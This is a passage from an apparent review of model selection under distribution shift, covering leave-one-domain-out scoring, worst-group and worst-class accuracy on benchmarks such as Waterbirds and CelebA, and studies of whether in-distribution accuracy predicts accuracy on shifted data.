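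### Mean and minimum combined on PACS and product reviews

Zaveri tested rules of this kind on ordinary benchmarks, with hyperparameter settings as the candidates and in-distribution validation as the baseline. The first experiment used PACS and Multi-Domain Sentiment, a collection of reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products. Each search tried 100 settings and kept the one with the best score. The new score gave equal weight to the mean and the minimum of the leave-one-domain-out accuracies. After seeing the results, Zaveri also tried putting only a quarter of the weight on the minimum.

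The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. Each figure is a mean over ten repetitions and four targets. The searches used particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of settings towards those that have scored well.

| Selection score | PACS | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 73.518 | **83.073** |
| Half mean, half minimum | 73.397 | 82.729 |
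| Three quarters mean, one quarter minimum | **73.828** | 82.665 |

With equal weights, accuracy changed by −0.121 points on PACS, with a 95% interval from −1.025 to +0.828, so the effect could be a small benefit or a small harm. On the reviews it changed by −0.344 points, with an interval from −0.651 to −0.045, and nine of the ten repetitions were worse. Random search also gave negative differences on both datasets. With the smaller weight, accuracy on PACS rose by 0.310 points, but most of the gain came from the sketches, and only four of ten repetitions improved.

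These are average results. The rule that emphasises the minimum barely improved accuracy on the worst target, where it might be expected to help, even though it needed three training runs per candidate instead of one. With equal weights, mean accuracy on the worst target rose from 52.9% to 53.0% on PACS and stayed at 79.85% on the reviews.

### A rule fixed before the final test

Zaveri then designed a more cautious rule. It keeps the 16 settings out of 64 with the highest in-distribution accuracy, then selects the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out mean minus the standard deviation across domains. Zaveri used the target accuracy of every setting on VLCS and Office-Home to design the rule, and fixed it before any training on two other datasets, Terra Incognita and SVIRO. SVIRO contains computer-generated images of the back seats of ten car models, and the task is to recognise what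 is on the seats.

The test covered 14 targets that had played no part in the design of the rule, with five training runs for each selected setting.

| Dataset | Targets | Wins | Losses | Mean change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 4 | 2 | 2 | +0.444 |
| SVIRO | 10 | 3 | 7 | −0.251 |
| Both, weighted equally | 14 | 5 | 9 | +0.097 |

The 95% interval for the combined change runs from −0.685 to +0.960. Changes on individual targets were much larger, ranging from a gain of 2.7 points at one camera site to a loss of 4.3 points on one car model. In all 14 cases, the setting chosen by the rule had a better mean-minus-deviation score than the one chosen by in-distribution validation, but it was more accurate on the target in only five.

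Settings ranked second to eighth by in-distribution accuracy won five times and lost three times, while those ranked ninth to sixteenth lost all six times. In Zaveri's later comparison of ten rules, however, a shorter list did worse. Across all four image datasets, reranking only the top eight lost 0.371 points relative to in-distribution validation, while reranking the top 16 gained 0.086. One other rule gained 0.062 points, and the remaining six alternatives lost accuracy.

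Choosing among the ten rules was also unreliable. Zaveri selected a rule on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, repeating this so that each dataset was the test set once. The average change was −0.425 points, mostly because of a loss of 1.857 points on VLCS.

### Good rankings and poor choices

Zaveri measured all 64 settings on every target in VLCS and Office-Home, so these results show how well each score ranks the candidates and how much accuracy its choice loses. This loss, called regret, is averaged over the eight targets and given in percentage points.

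| Source score | Rank correlation, VLCS | Rank correlation, Office-Home | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | **0.806** | 0.941 | **0.943** |
| Leave-one-domain-out mean | 0.668 | **0.980** | 2.063 |
| The same mean minus standard deviation | 0.524 | 0.969 | 1.161 |

Subtracting the standard deviation lowered the rank correlation with target accuracy on both datasets but nearly halved the regret of the leave-one-domain-out mean. A score can rank the many poor settings correctly and still misorder the few best ones, and only the top of the ranking affects the choice. A high rank correlation, like those Hwang and colleagues report, is therefore limited evidence that a rule selects well, and their count of correct choices is more direct evidence.

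Variation between training seeds also makes it harder to rank the best settings. In the 14-target test, the fixed rule chose a different setting from in-distribution validation for every target, but for 11 targets the difference in accuracy changed sign across the five seeds. The typical standard deviation between seeds was 2.3 points on Terra Incognita and 1.2 on SVIRO, both much larger than the average effects.

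### Why the two studies disagree

The studies compare against different baselines. Hwang and colleagues show that worst-plus-gap beats the leave-one-domain-out mean, and a penalty for variation also does better than that mean in Zaveri's regret figures. Zaveri's negative result comes from comparing with in-distribution validation, which Hwang and colleagues did not test. A penalty could therefore improve leave-one-domain-out validation without making it better than in-distribution validation, which requires less computation.

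Hwang and colleagues measure success by the highest error over many domains, while Zaveri mainly uses average accuracy over targets. In the 14-target test, the lowest target accuracy rose under the fixed rule, from 20.4% to 21.6% on Terra Incognita and from 84.3% to 85.3% on SVIRO. Each figure is the minimum of a few noisy results, so this is only weak evidence that the rule helps in the worst case.

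Including domains where the shortcut is reversed probably matters more than the choice of measure. Across the 101 colour settings, a model that used only colour would have an average error of 50%, twice that of the shape model, so selecting by the average over all domains would also rule it out. The leave-one-domain-out mean fails there because the colour link runs in the same direction in most of the source domains. Camera sites and car models differ in many smaller ways, and a setting that does well on average may also be close to the best for the worst site.

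Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers on fixed image features and varied only the strength of regularisation. On natural and computer-generated benchmarks, the best strength for the worst held-out domain was very similar to the best strength for average performance, so scoring by the worst domain adds little in such cases.

Experiments by Li and colleagues show that holding out domains can help. They compared choosing the regularisation strength by in-distribution validation with choosing it by the leave-one-domain-out mean. They made 11 comparisons, one on the raw pixels of Rotated MNIST and ten on features from two pretrained networks. The leave-one-domain-out mean gave higher accuracy in eight of the 11 and was at most 0.2 points behind in the other three. With the larger network, it raised accuracy from 38.8% to 45.4% on Terra Incognita and from 95.3% to 97.2% on SVIRO, the two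 datasets in Zaveri's final test. In-distribution validation had chosen much weaker regularisation on both.

Li and colleagues attribute the opposite result in DomainBed to noisy tuning of neural networks. The benefit may also depend on how much the candidates can overfit. Zaveri trained only the upper layers of a network, for 200 steps, which may have kept even the least regularised settings from overfitting the source domains.

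The candidate models also differ. DomainBed includes several algorithms designed to ignore features whose link to the label varies, so better models are available for a score that detects shortcuts to identify. Zaveri's 64 settings are all ERM with different learning rates, weight penalties and similar options, and perhaps none would avoid a strong shortcut. The best setting beat the median by between 2.8 and 9.5 points on each target, but in-distribution validation already came within 0.943 points of the best on average, which left little room for a better selection rule to improve the results.

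A domain that is hard for every candidate also causes a problem on natural data. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) proves that, when noise levels differ between domains, training for the lowest maximum squared error can amount to fitting the noisiest domain alone. Selection by the worst score can fail in the same way. In Zaveri's experiment, models averaged about 93% when photographs were the target domain and 53% when sketches were. If sketches are one of the source domains, nearly every candidate will probably score lowest on them, which would reduce the rule to validation on sketches.

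*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) proposes a compromise between optimising average and worst-domain error in training, which is to minimise the error that a model stays below on a chosen share of domains, such as 90%. Selecting models by this measure would prevent one exceptional domain from determining the choice. But with fewer than ten held-out domains, the observed 90th percentile is the worst score, unless the developer assumes a shape for the distribution of errors.

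### The choice of held-out domains

The colour and shape models from the first example also show how much model selection depends on which domains the developer has. Suppose colour matches the label in 10% of target cases, and the developer scores both models on one of three sets of domains. The shape model has an error of 25% in every domain, so it scores 25 on every measure. The table gives the colour model's scores.

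| How often colour matches the label | Colour model's errors | Mean | Worst | Worst plus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 10, 20 | 15 | 20 | Undefined |
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 90%, 80%, 20% | 10, 20, 80 | 36.7 | 80 | 150 |

With the first set, the mean and the worst error both select the colour model. When the second set adds the 70% domain, the worst error and worst-plus-gap reject the colour model, but the mean still selects it. Colour still points in the usual direction in that domain, but it is less reliable than shape. With a reversed domain in the set, every measure selects the shape model. Worst-domain scoring therefore has an advantage over the mean only with the second set.

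Salaudeen and Koyejo made almost the same change with trained networks. They took the three Colored MNIST domains, where colour matches the label in 90%, 80% and 10% of cases, and added a fourth domain where it matches in either 70% or 20%. These are the accuracies with the 10% domain as the target:

| Training method | With the 70% domain added | With the 20% domain added |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.3 | 52.6 |
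| IRM | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| Group DRO | 36.4 | 71.4 |
| VREx | 19.5 | 59.4 |

Salaudeen and Koyejo trained on the added domain and selected models with target labels, so their results show how the available domains change the candidate models, not how well a source-only rule would choose among them. Adding one reversed source domain raised ERM's accuracy on the target by 36 points but lowered its accuracy on the 90% domain from 72.8% to 58.4%.

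The added domain also changed the ranking of methods, which could change whether a researcher recommends IRM. Among the six existing methods compared, IRM had the highest worst-domain accuracy with the 70% domain and the lowest with the 20% domain, where it was only one point behind ERM.

Some experiments use a validation set in which a shortcut learned in training fails. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) trains on coloured digits where colour matches the label in 95% and 70% of cases, validates where it matches in 20%, and tests where it matches in 10%. A model that relies on colour would score about 20% in validation, against 75% for one that relies on shape, so plain validation accuracy is enough to reject the shortcut. The researchers could arrange this because they had created the shift. In another coloured-digit task, validation on a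 held-out colour missed many better settings. Lewis and colleagues suggest that different validation folds or a different metric might have found them.

Missing domains also weakened the scores' correlation with the true worst case on more natural images. When Hwang and colleagues drew sources from all four styles in corrupted PACS, the average rank correlation was 0.74 for worst-plus-gap and 0.69 for the mean. When they left one style out of the sources, the correlations fell to 0.48 and 0.37. Omitting a style lowered the correlation more than using the mean instead of worst-plus-gap did.

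## Experiments on worst-group accuracy with and without group labels

The selection rules in the previous section must account for domains the developer has never seen. Worst-group accuracy addresses an easier problem, because every group in the target also occurs in the training data. However, many datasets lack the attribute labels it requires. Most experiments on the value of those labels include the same two image tasks.

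### Waterbirds and CelebA

The shortcut is the background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA, where few blond people are men. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists the number of images in each group. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) measures ERM's accuracy on each group.

| Task | Group | Training images | ERM test accuracy |
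|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 95.1 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 99.3 |
| CelebA | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 89.1 |
| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 | 47.2 |

Average accuracy barely reflects ERM's failure on blond men because they make up only 0.9% of the photographs. If ERM classified all of them correctly instead of fewer than half, its average accuracy would rise by less than half a percentage point. A Waterbirds model that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly but misclassify every image in the two smallest groups.

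The two tasks' validation sets differ in group balance, which affects the results below. CelebA's has about the same proportions as its training set, with 182 blond men among 19,867 photographs. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues put half of the validation birds of each type on each background. With the training proportions, the 1,199 validation images would have included about 14 waterbirds on land instead of well over 100. They did this to get stable hyperparameters, and they warn that tuning by worst-group accuracy may be noisier on a skewed validation set. A developer who splits the available data at random will have a skewed one.

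### Changing only the selection rule

Just Train Twice is meant to improve accuracy on rare groups without labels showing which training examples belong to them. It trains one network with ERM for a limited time, then trains a second on a dataset in which the examples misclassified by the first network appear many more times. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land were 1.2% of the training images but 19% of the first network's errors. The developer has to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the misclassified examples.

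Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose these settings twice, once by worst-group validation accuracy and once by average validation accuracy. They did the same for two other methods that use no group labels in training. CVaR DRO minimises the average loss over the fraction of training examples with the highest loss. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples on which the biased network has high loss. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

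| Method | Waterbirds, tuned by average | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | CelebA, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Just Train Twice lost 24.2 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 40.5 on CelebA when it was tuned by average rather than worst-group accuracy. Tuned by average accuracy, it did worse than ERM tuned by worst-group accuracy. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues found that tuning by average accuracy usually led to weaker regularisation and longer training, which help a network fit the common groups but make it less accurate on the rare ones.

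Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, made the same comparison for seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are the shortcut. In CivilComments, it decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is any mention of certain identities, such as a religion. Four of the methods only balance the data, either by sampling small classes or groups more often (reweighting) or by discarding examples from large ones (subsampling). They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method on each dataset and ran each setting five times. The table gives worst-group test accuracy averaged over the four datasets.

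| Method | Group labels in training | Selected by worst group | Selected by average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| Class reweighting | No | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | **80.5** | 65.6 | 14.9 |

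Group labels helped more in model selection than in training. ERM averaged 73.5% worst-group accuracy when group labels were used only for selection, while Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example, averaged 65.6% when they were used only for training.

Group subsampling lost the least. It cuts every group to the size of the smallest, so it trains on only 224 Waterbirds images. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularisation and no early stopping, group subsampling lost 1.5 points, while the other methods lost between 6.5 and 12. A poor selection rule has less effect when most of the candidates are acceptable.

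The selection rule also changes how methods rank. Group DRO comes first when models are selected by worst-group accuracy, and group subsampling comes first under average accuracy. Switching from worst-group to average accuracy also moves Just Train Twice from slightly above ERM to below it. In the earlier comparison, Learning from Failure rises from last place to second on both datasets when tuning uses worst-group instead of average accuracy. A ranking of training methods is therefore incomplete without the selection rule.

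Tuning carefully for worst-group accuracy also improves ERM. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies of 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues reached 72.6% and 47.2% by tuning for the worst group, and Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% and 79.7% with a wide search. The three studies differ in other ways, such as batch size, so the selection rule does not explain the whole increase. Just Train Twice beat ERM by an average of 16.2 points in its original study but by 0.6 points in the study by Idrissi and colleagues, so much of the original lead probably came from a weakly tuned baseline.

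### Does tuning on group labels count as using them?

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues describe Just Train Twice as working without group information in training, and they say openly that it needs group labels for validation. The argument for counting this as an advantage is cost. The standard validation sets are two to ten times smaller than the training sets, and a developer may not have to label all of them. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues repeated the tuning with smaller validation sets and measured worst-group test accuracy:

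| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| One fifth | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| One tenth | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| One twentieth | 76.0 | 82.2 |

One tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, was enough to find good settings. One twentieth was too small, perhaps because it contains only about seven waterbirds on land. On CelebA, accuracy did not fall even with one twentieth of the validation set, which has about nine blond men. The three identical CelebA figures suggest that the same settings were selected each time, which can happen when few candidates are competitive. The results have no error estimates and cover one method, so they do not establish a safe minimum size. The Waterbirds figures also depend on the balanced validation set, since 119 images in the training proportions would include only one or two waterbirds on land.

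Idrissi and colleagues disagree, stressing that every method they tested needs attribute labels for model selection, even those that train without them. Developers must also identify a shortcut before they can label it, and Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues accept that this may be difficult in real applications. Developers who have the labels can use them for training as well as selection. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), for example, keeps a trained network's features and refits only its last layer on group-balanced data, usually the validation set.

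Yang and colleagues tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. In the setting without attribute labels in training or validation, Just Train Twice averaged 60.1% worst-group accuracy and ERM averaged 59.9%. On CelebA, Just Train Twice was 9.3 points worse than ERM. Just Train Twice does reduce the need for group labels in training, but these results do not support using it when there are no group labels at all.

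Later work has made the distinction more explicit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, sort methods by where they use group labels and whether they use validation labels only for selection or also to fit part of the model. These are some of the worst-group accuracies they list:

| Use of group labels | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
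| None | XRM with group DRO | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| Validation, for selection | Just Train Twice | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| Validation, for fitting and selection | DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| Validation, for fitting and selection | ProME | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |
| Training, plus validation for selection | Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |

Apart from ProME's, the figures come from earlier papers with different protocols, so gaps of a few points mean little. The result for XRM, which infers the groups, is harder to dismiss because XRM uses no group labels and still beats the ERM models that Idrissi and colleagues tuned with them. It does so on all three datasets, by 9.4 points on CelebA and 10.9 on CivilComments. The 2021 finding that every method needs labelled validation data therefore no longer holds on these benchmarks. Many researchers still use such data. In 2025, for example, Jo and colleagues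 selected their models by worst-group validation accuracy.

### Worst-class accuracy

A developer without attribute labels still has class labels and can select by worst-class accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested this as a way to choose when to stop training, in a benchmark of more than 10,000 trained models. For each run, they compared the checkpoint chosen using a score, such as worst-class accuracy, with the one that had the highest worst-group test accuracy. The table shows how many points of worst-group test accuracy were lost on average for four of their 14 scores.

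| Selection score | All 12 datasets | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | CXRMultisite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | **2.4** | **0.8** | 5.0 | **0.4** | **6.9** |
| Balanced accuracy | 3.4 | 1.3 | **4.4** | 1.3 | **6.9** |
| Overall accuracy | 10.2 | 7.2 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 8.2 |
| Lowest calibration error | 17.9 | 11.0 | 20.5 | 20.3 | 8.2 |

The comparison is strict because the reference checkpoint was selected on the test set, so even a rule that uses group labels would do somewhat worse. In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues found that selecting by worst-class instead of worst-group accuracy on the validation set lowered average accuracy by less than two points.

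Worst-class accuracy works when the rare group belongs to a small class, because that group then has more weight in the score. Blond men are 0.9% of the CelebA test photographs but 6.8% of the blond ones. Even so, based on the group accuracies given earlier, ERM's accuracy would be about 86% on the whole blond class, compared with 47.2% on blond men. The loss on Waterbirds is small partly because the validation set is balanced, so waterbirds on land make up half of the waterbird class.

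Selecting by worst-class accuracy fails most clearly on CXRMultisite. Yang and colleagues combined chest X-rays from two hospitals so that 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. A model that recognises the hospital instead of the disease can be right on about 90% of each class and wrong on everyone else, giving it a worst-class accuracy of about 90% but a worst-group accuracy of zero. On this dataset, selecting by worst-class accuracy was only 1.3 points better than selecting by overall accuracy. The second-largest loss, 5.3 points, was on NICO++, where some combinations of object and background do not occur in the training data.

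### Inferred groups

Another substitute is to guess the groups. Some methods cluster a network's features and treat the clusters as groups. Others, such as Just Train Twice, use the examples that a first network gets wrong. In Just Train Twice, those errors included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but about four in five of the errors belonged to other groups. On CelebA, the errors included 94.7% of the blond men, who made up only 9.4% of the errors. A developer who used accuracy on such examples to estimate worst-group accuracy would mostly be measuring accuracy on other groups.

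Another weakness, according to Wang and colleagues, is that groups supplied by a separate network may not match the mistakes of the network that the developer is training. ProME therefore infers groups from the network in training. It averages the features of each class, measures how much closer each example is to its own class average than to the other, and splits the training data at the median. Examples that contradict the shortcut should fall mostly in the lower half.

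Wang and colleagues prove that the error on the worst true group is at most the worst error on an inferred group plus ρ. Here ρ is an upper limit on the distance, from 0 to 1, between any true group and its matching inferred group. They did not estimate ρ, but on Waterbirds it must be at least 0.97, because each of the two inferred groups has about 2,400 images and the 56 waterbirds on land can make up at most 2.3% of either. With ρ this large, the theorem guarantees almost nothing about accuracy on waterbirds on land. The split may still help in training, but the inferred groups are too coarse to certify accuracy on the rarest true group.

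### Ranking checkpoints after repair

DFR works because a network with poor worst-group accuracy can still have useful features. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that a developer who plans to refit the last layer should compare checkpoints after this repair. ProME does so as follows:

1. Keep several checkpoints from training, including the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy before repair.
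2. Freeze each checkpoint's features and fit a new last layer on the validation data, giving every group equal weight.
3. Compute the worst-group validation accuracy of each repaired network and use the best one.

Results on Waterbirds show how much repair can change the comparison between four versions of the training stage. The versions differ in how they infer groups and whether they penalise differences between those groups.

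| Training version | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Groups by loss, current network | 81.15 | 91.59 |
| Groups by feature margin, current network | 78.85 | 90.34 |
| The same without the penalty | 72.95 | 90.71 |
| Groups by feature margin, earlier network | 68.95 | 90.60 |

Repair reduced the range from 12.2 points to 1.25, and the version that was worst before repair finished slightly ahead of the one that had been second. The remaining differences are about as large as the variation between seeds, so on this dataset repair mostly made the choice of version less important.

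On CelebA, repairing a single checkpoint gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.94%. Choosing among several repaired checkpoints gave 89.31% when Wang and colleagues saved them at fixed steps and 89.87% when they picked them at random. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so if they are the worst group, the gain from 86.94% to 89.31% is about four more correctly classified images. Wang and colleagues also did not compare ranking before and after repair on the same set of checkpoints, so the gain may come from having more candidates.

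ProME uses the same validation examples to fit the new layers and to rank them. A layer can therefore rank first because it fits the noise in a small group, and the top score will be too high. Holding back some labelled examples for ranking would avoid this but leave fewer for fitting.

Refitting the last layer on validation data gave 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 73.8% with group-balanced training data. Part of this benefit comes from how the benchmark was built, because the validation set has more waterbirds on land than the training set, which would be unusual in practice. On CelebA, where the training set has far more blond men than the validation set, the advantage was only 1.8 points.

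### Unnamed groups and shifts within groups

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups the developer has defined, but group DRO can still help when those groups are slightly wrong. Sagawa and colleagues trained it on CelebA with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. Lipstick is a good substitute for gender in these photographs, and an attribute unrelated to the shortcut would not offer the same protection. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on another.

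Even when groups are correctly identified, their makeup can differ between validation and the target, and accuracy in the target can then fall below the lowest group accuracy measured in validation. Jo and colleagues tested such a change in blond men, the rarest group in CelebA. From this group, they trained only on men without glasses and tested only on men with glasses.

| Method | Original CelebA | Blond men with glasses at test |
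|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| LISA | 89.3 | 60.6 |
| PDE | 91.0 | 56.3 |
| DFR, fitted on training data | 80.7 | 50.3 |
| Jo and colleagues | 90.4 | 72.1 |

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by 29.5 points, while its average accuracy barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.4%. Worst-group validation accuracy cannot reveal such a failure if the blond men in the validation set do not wear glasses either. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the shifted scores are probably noisy, but the drops are much larger than the variation between seeds.

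The method by Jo and colleagues allows for some change within each group. During training, it moves each example's features a short distance in the direction that increases the loss, and moves them further in smaller groups. It still lost 18.3 points on the shifted test.

A similar change on Waterbirds had a much smaller effect. With the dataset's labels corrected, group DRO scored 94.1% without the shift. It scored 2.4 points lower, at 91.7%, when the waterbirds on land were all ducks and other waterfowl in training and all seabirds at test. The original dataset mislabels three land species as waterbirds, and group DRO scored 90.6% on it. Correcting the labels therefore raised the score by 3.5 points, more than the gap between most recent methods on this benchmark.

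### The trade-off with precision

A model with high worst-group accuracy can still produce many false alarms. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Worst-case precision is the lowest precision across classes, where precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct.

The CelebA test set shows how this can happen. With the group accuracies given earlier, ERM would label about 2,830 people blond, and about 81% of those labels would be correct. Suppose another model is 88% accurate on every group. Its worst-group accuracy is 88%, compared with 47.2% for ERM, but it would label about 2,080 of the 17,302 non-blond people blond, and only 53% of its "blond" labels would be correct. Because the blond class is small, a modest error rate in the large groups produces almost as many false "blond" labels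 as correct ones.

Yang and colleagues consider this most worrying in medical diagnosis, where a false alarm can lead to unnecessary tests or treatment. A developer who selects by worst-group accuracy could set a minimum precision for each class and reject any model that falls below it. Precision requires only class labels, but the validation set must have the class proportions expected in use, because precision depends on how common each class is.

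## Studies of whether in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Using held-out domains and group labels requires extra training runs or labelling. A developer could skip both if the most accurate model on ordinary validation data were usually the most accurate on the target too. Researchers test how often this holds by comparing in-distribution accuracy with target accuracy across hundreds or thousands of trained models.

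Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) made the best-known comparison, using more than 3,000 models, in *Accuracy on the Line*. For each shift, they trained many models on one distribution, varying the architecture, hyperparameters, amount of data and length of training. They tested every model on held-out data from that distribution and on data from a shifted one, then plotted the two accuracies against each other and fitted a straight line.

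Both axes use the probit transform, which replaces an accuracy with the point where the standard normal cumulative curve reaches it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The transform keeps the models in the same order but stretches the scale near 100%, where one extra point removes a large share of the remaining errors. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in transformed target accuracy that the line accounts for.

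| Training data | Shifted test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs collected in the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in the same way (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 | 162 |
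| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing the hyperparameters, training for longer or adding data from the same distribution moved models along the line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under shift, but not off it. The satellite result matters most for worst-domain selection because the benchmark scores each model on its worst region of the world. In-distribution accuracy still predicted this worst-region score very well.

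The tissue slides in *WILDS* were the clearest exception. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. On the wildlife photographs, pretrained networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, so a developer could not compare the two kinds by in-distribution accuracy alone.

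### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues show how a line can arise in a simple setting with two equally common classes. In the training distribution, the classes have centres μ and −μ, and examples scatter around them equally in all d directions with standard deviation σ. On the target, the first centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, the second moves to the opposite point, and the scatter becomes γσ. For a linear classifier with weights θ,

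Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ)/|θ|

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights line up with the direction of the shift. In many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If β/γσ is 1, then with 95% confidence it changes a classifier's target accuracy by no more than about 1 point in 10,000 dimensions, but by up to 11 points in 100.

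The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. This condition fails when a shortcut feature's correlation with the label reverses, because some models rely on that feature more than others. The shape of the data's covariance must also stay the same, which may explain why in-distribution accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy on images with random noise. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

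### What a strong line allows

If the line holds on the target, in-distribution validation is enough to rank the candidates. Miller and colleagues draw this conclusion only for such shifts. For some shifts, including the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, they conjecture that every model trained with ERM has a target accuracy within 1 percentage point of a fitted curve. If they are right and the curve rises, the candidate with the highest in-distribution accuracy is at most 2 points behind the best one on the target.

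A high R² does not limit how far individual models can fall from the line, because R² also depends on how widely the models differ in accuracy. For example, if in-distribution accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across a large collection of models, target accuracy rises point for point with it, and R² is 0.90 (ignoring the probit transform), then the scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If a shortlist of good models has the same line and scatter, but its in-distribution accuracies have a standard deviation of only 1 point, R² within the shortlist is 0.08.

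If the scatter is normally distributed, a candidate that beats another by one point in-distribution would also beat it on the target only 58% of the time. If 20 candidates tied in-distribution, the best of them would score about 6 points higher on the target than one picked at random. With an R² of 0.99, these figures become 76% and 2 points.

Published collections of models tend to be broad. Miller and colleagues include nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests, which few developers would shortlist for photographs. Those models widen the range of accuracies and raise R², but they don't make it easier to choose among the best networks. Similarly, Zaveri's source scores could correlate well with target accuracy over 64 settings and still lead to poor choices.

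### Falling lines on real data

When models rely on a shortcut, accuracy on the target should sometimes fall as in-distribution accuracy rises, but large studies almost never found this pattern. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that this was partly because of which models the studies included.

Their main experiment used the tissue slides. They took ten networks that differed only in pretraining seed, froze the features and retrained each network's last layer with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 ERM models. They then repeated the retraining with a method that fits 24 classifiers at once and penalises them for responding to the same features, which gave 24,000 more models with a much wider range of accuracies.

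With longer ERM training, nearly every pretrained network became more accurate in-distribution and less accurate on the new hospital. The changes were small, and some are visible only in close-up plots spanning a couple of percentage points on each axis. The pattern was clearer in the penalised classifiers. Their target accuracy first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell, so in-distribution validation would select a model past the peak in target accuracy.

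The negative correlations disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the ERM models trained for ten epochs and put all ten pretrained networks on one graph. The points formed a vertical line because the models had almost equal in-distribution accuracies but very different target accuracies. Differences between the pretrained networks had hidden the trend within each one. Discarding models with lower in-distribution accuracy before plotting has a similar effect. Teney and colleagues criticise the study that introduced Spawrious, another shortcut benchmark, for reporting no correlation when every method in it had reached 98–99% in-distribution accuracy.

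On the same slides, in-distribution validation can therefore favour checkpoints of a network that has been trained for too long, and it gives a developer almost no basis for choosing among networks with different pretraining seeds. The penalised classifiers are weaker evidence about everyday practice, since most developers would not have them as candidates.

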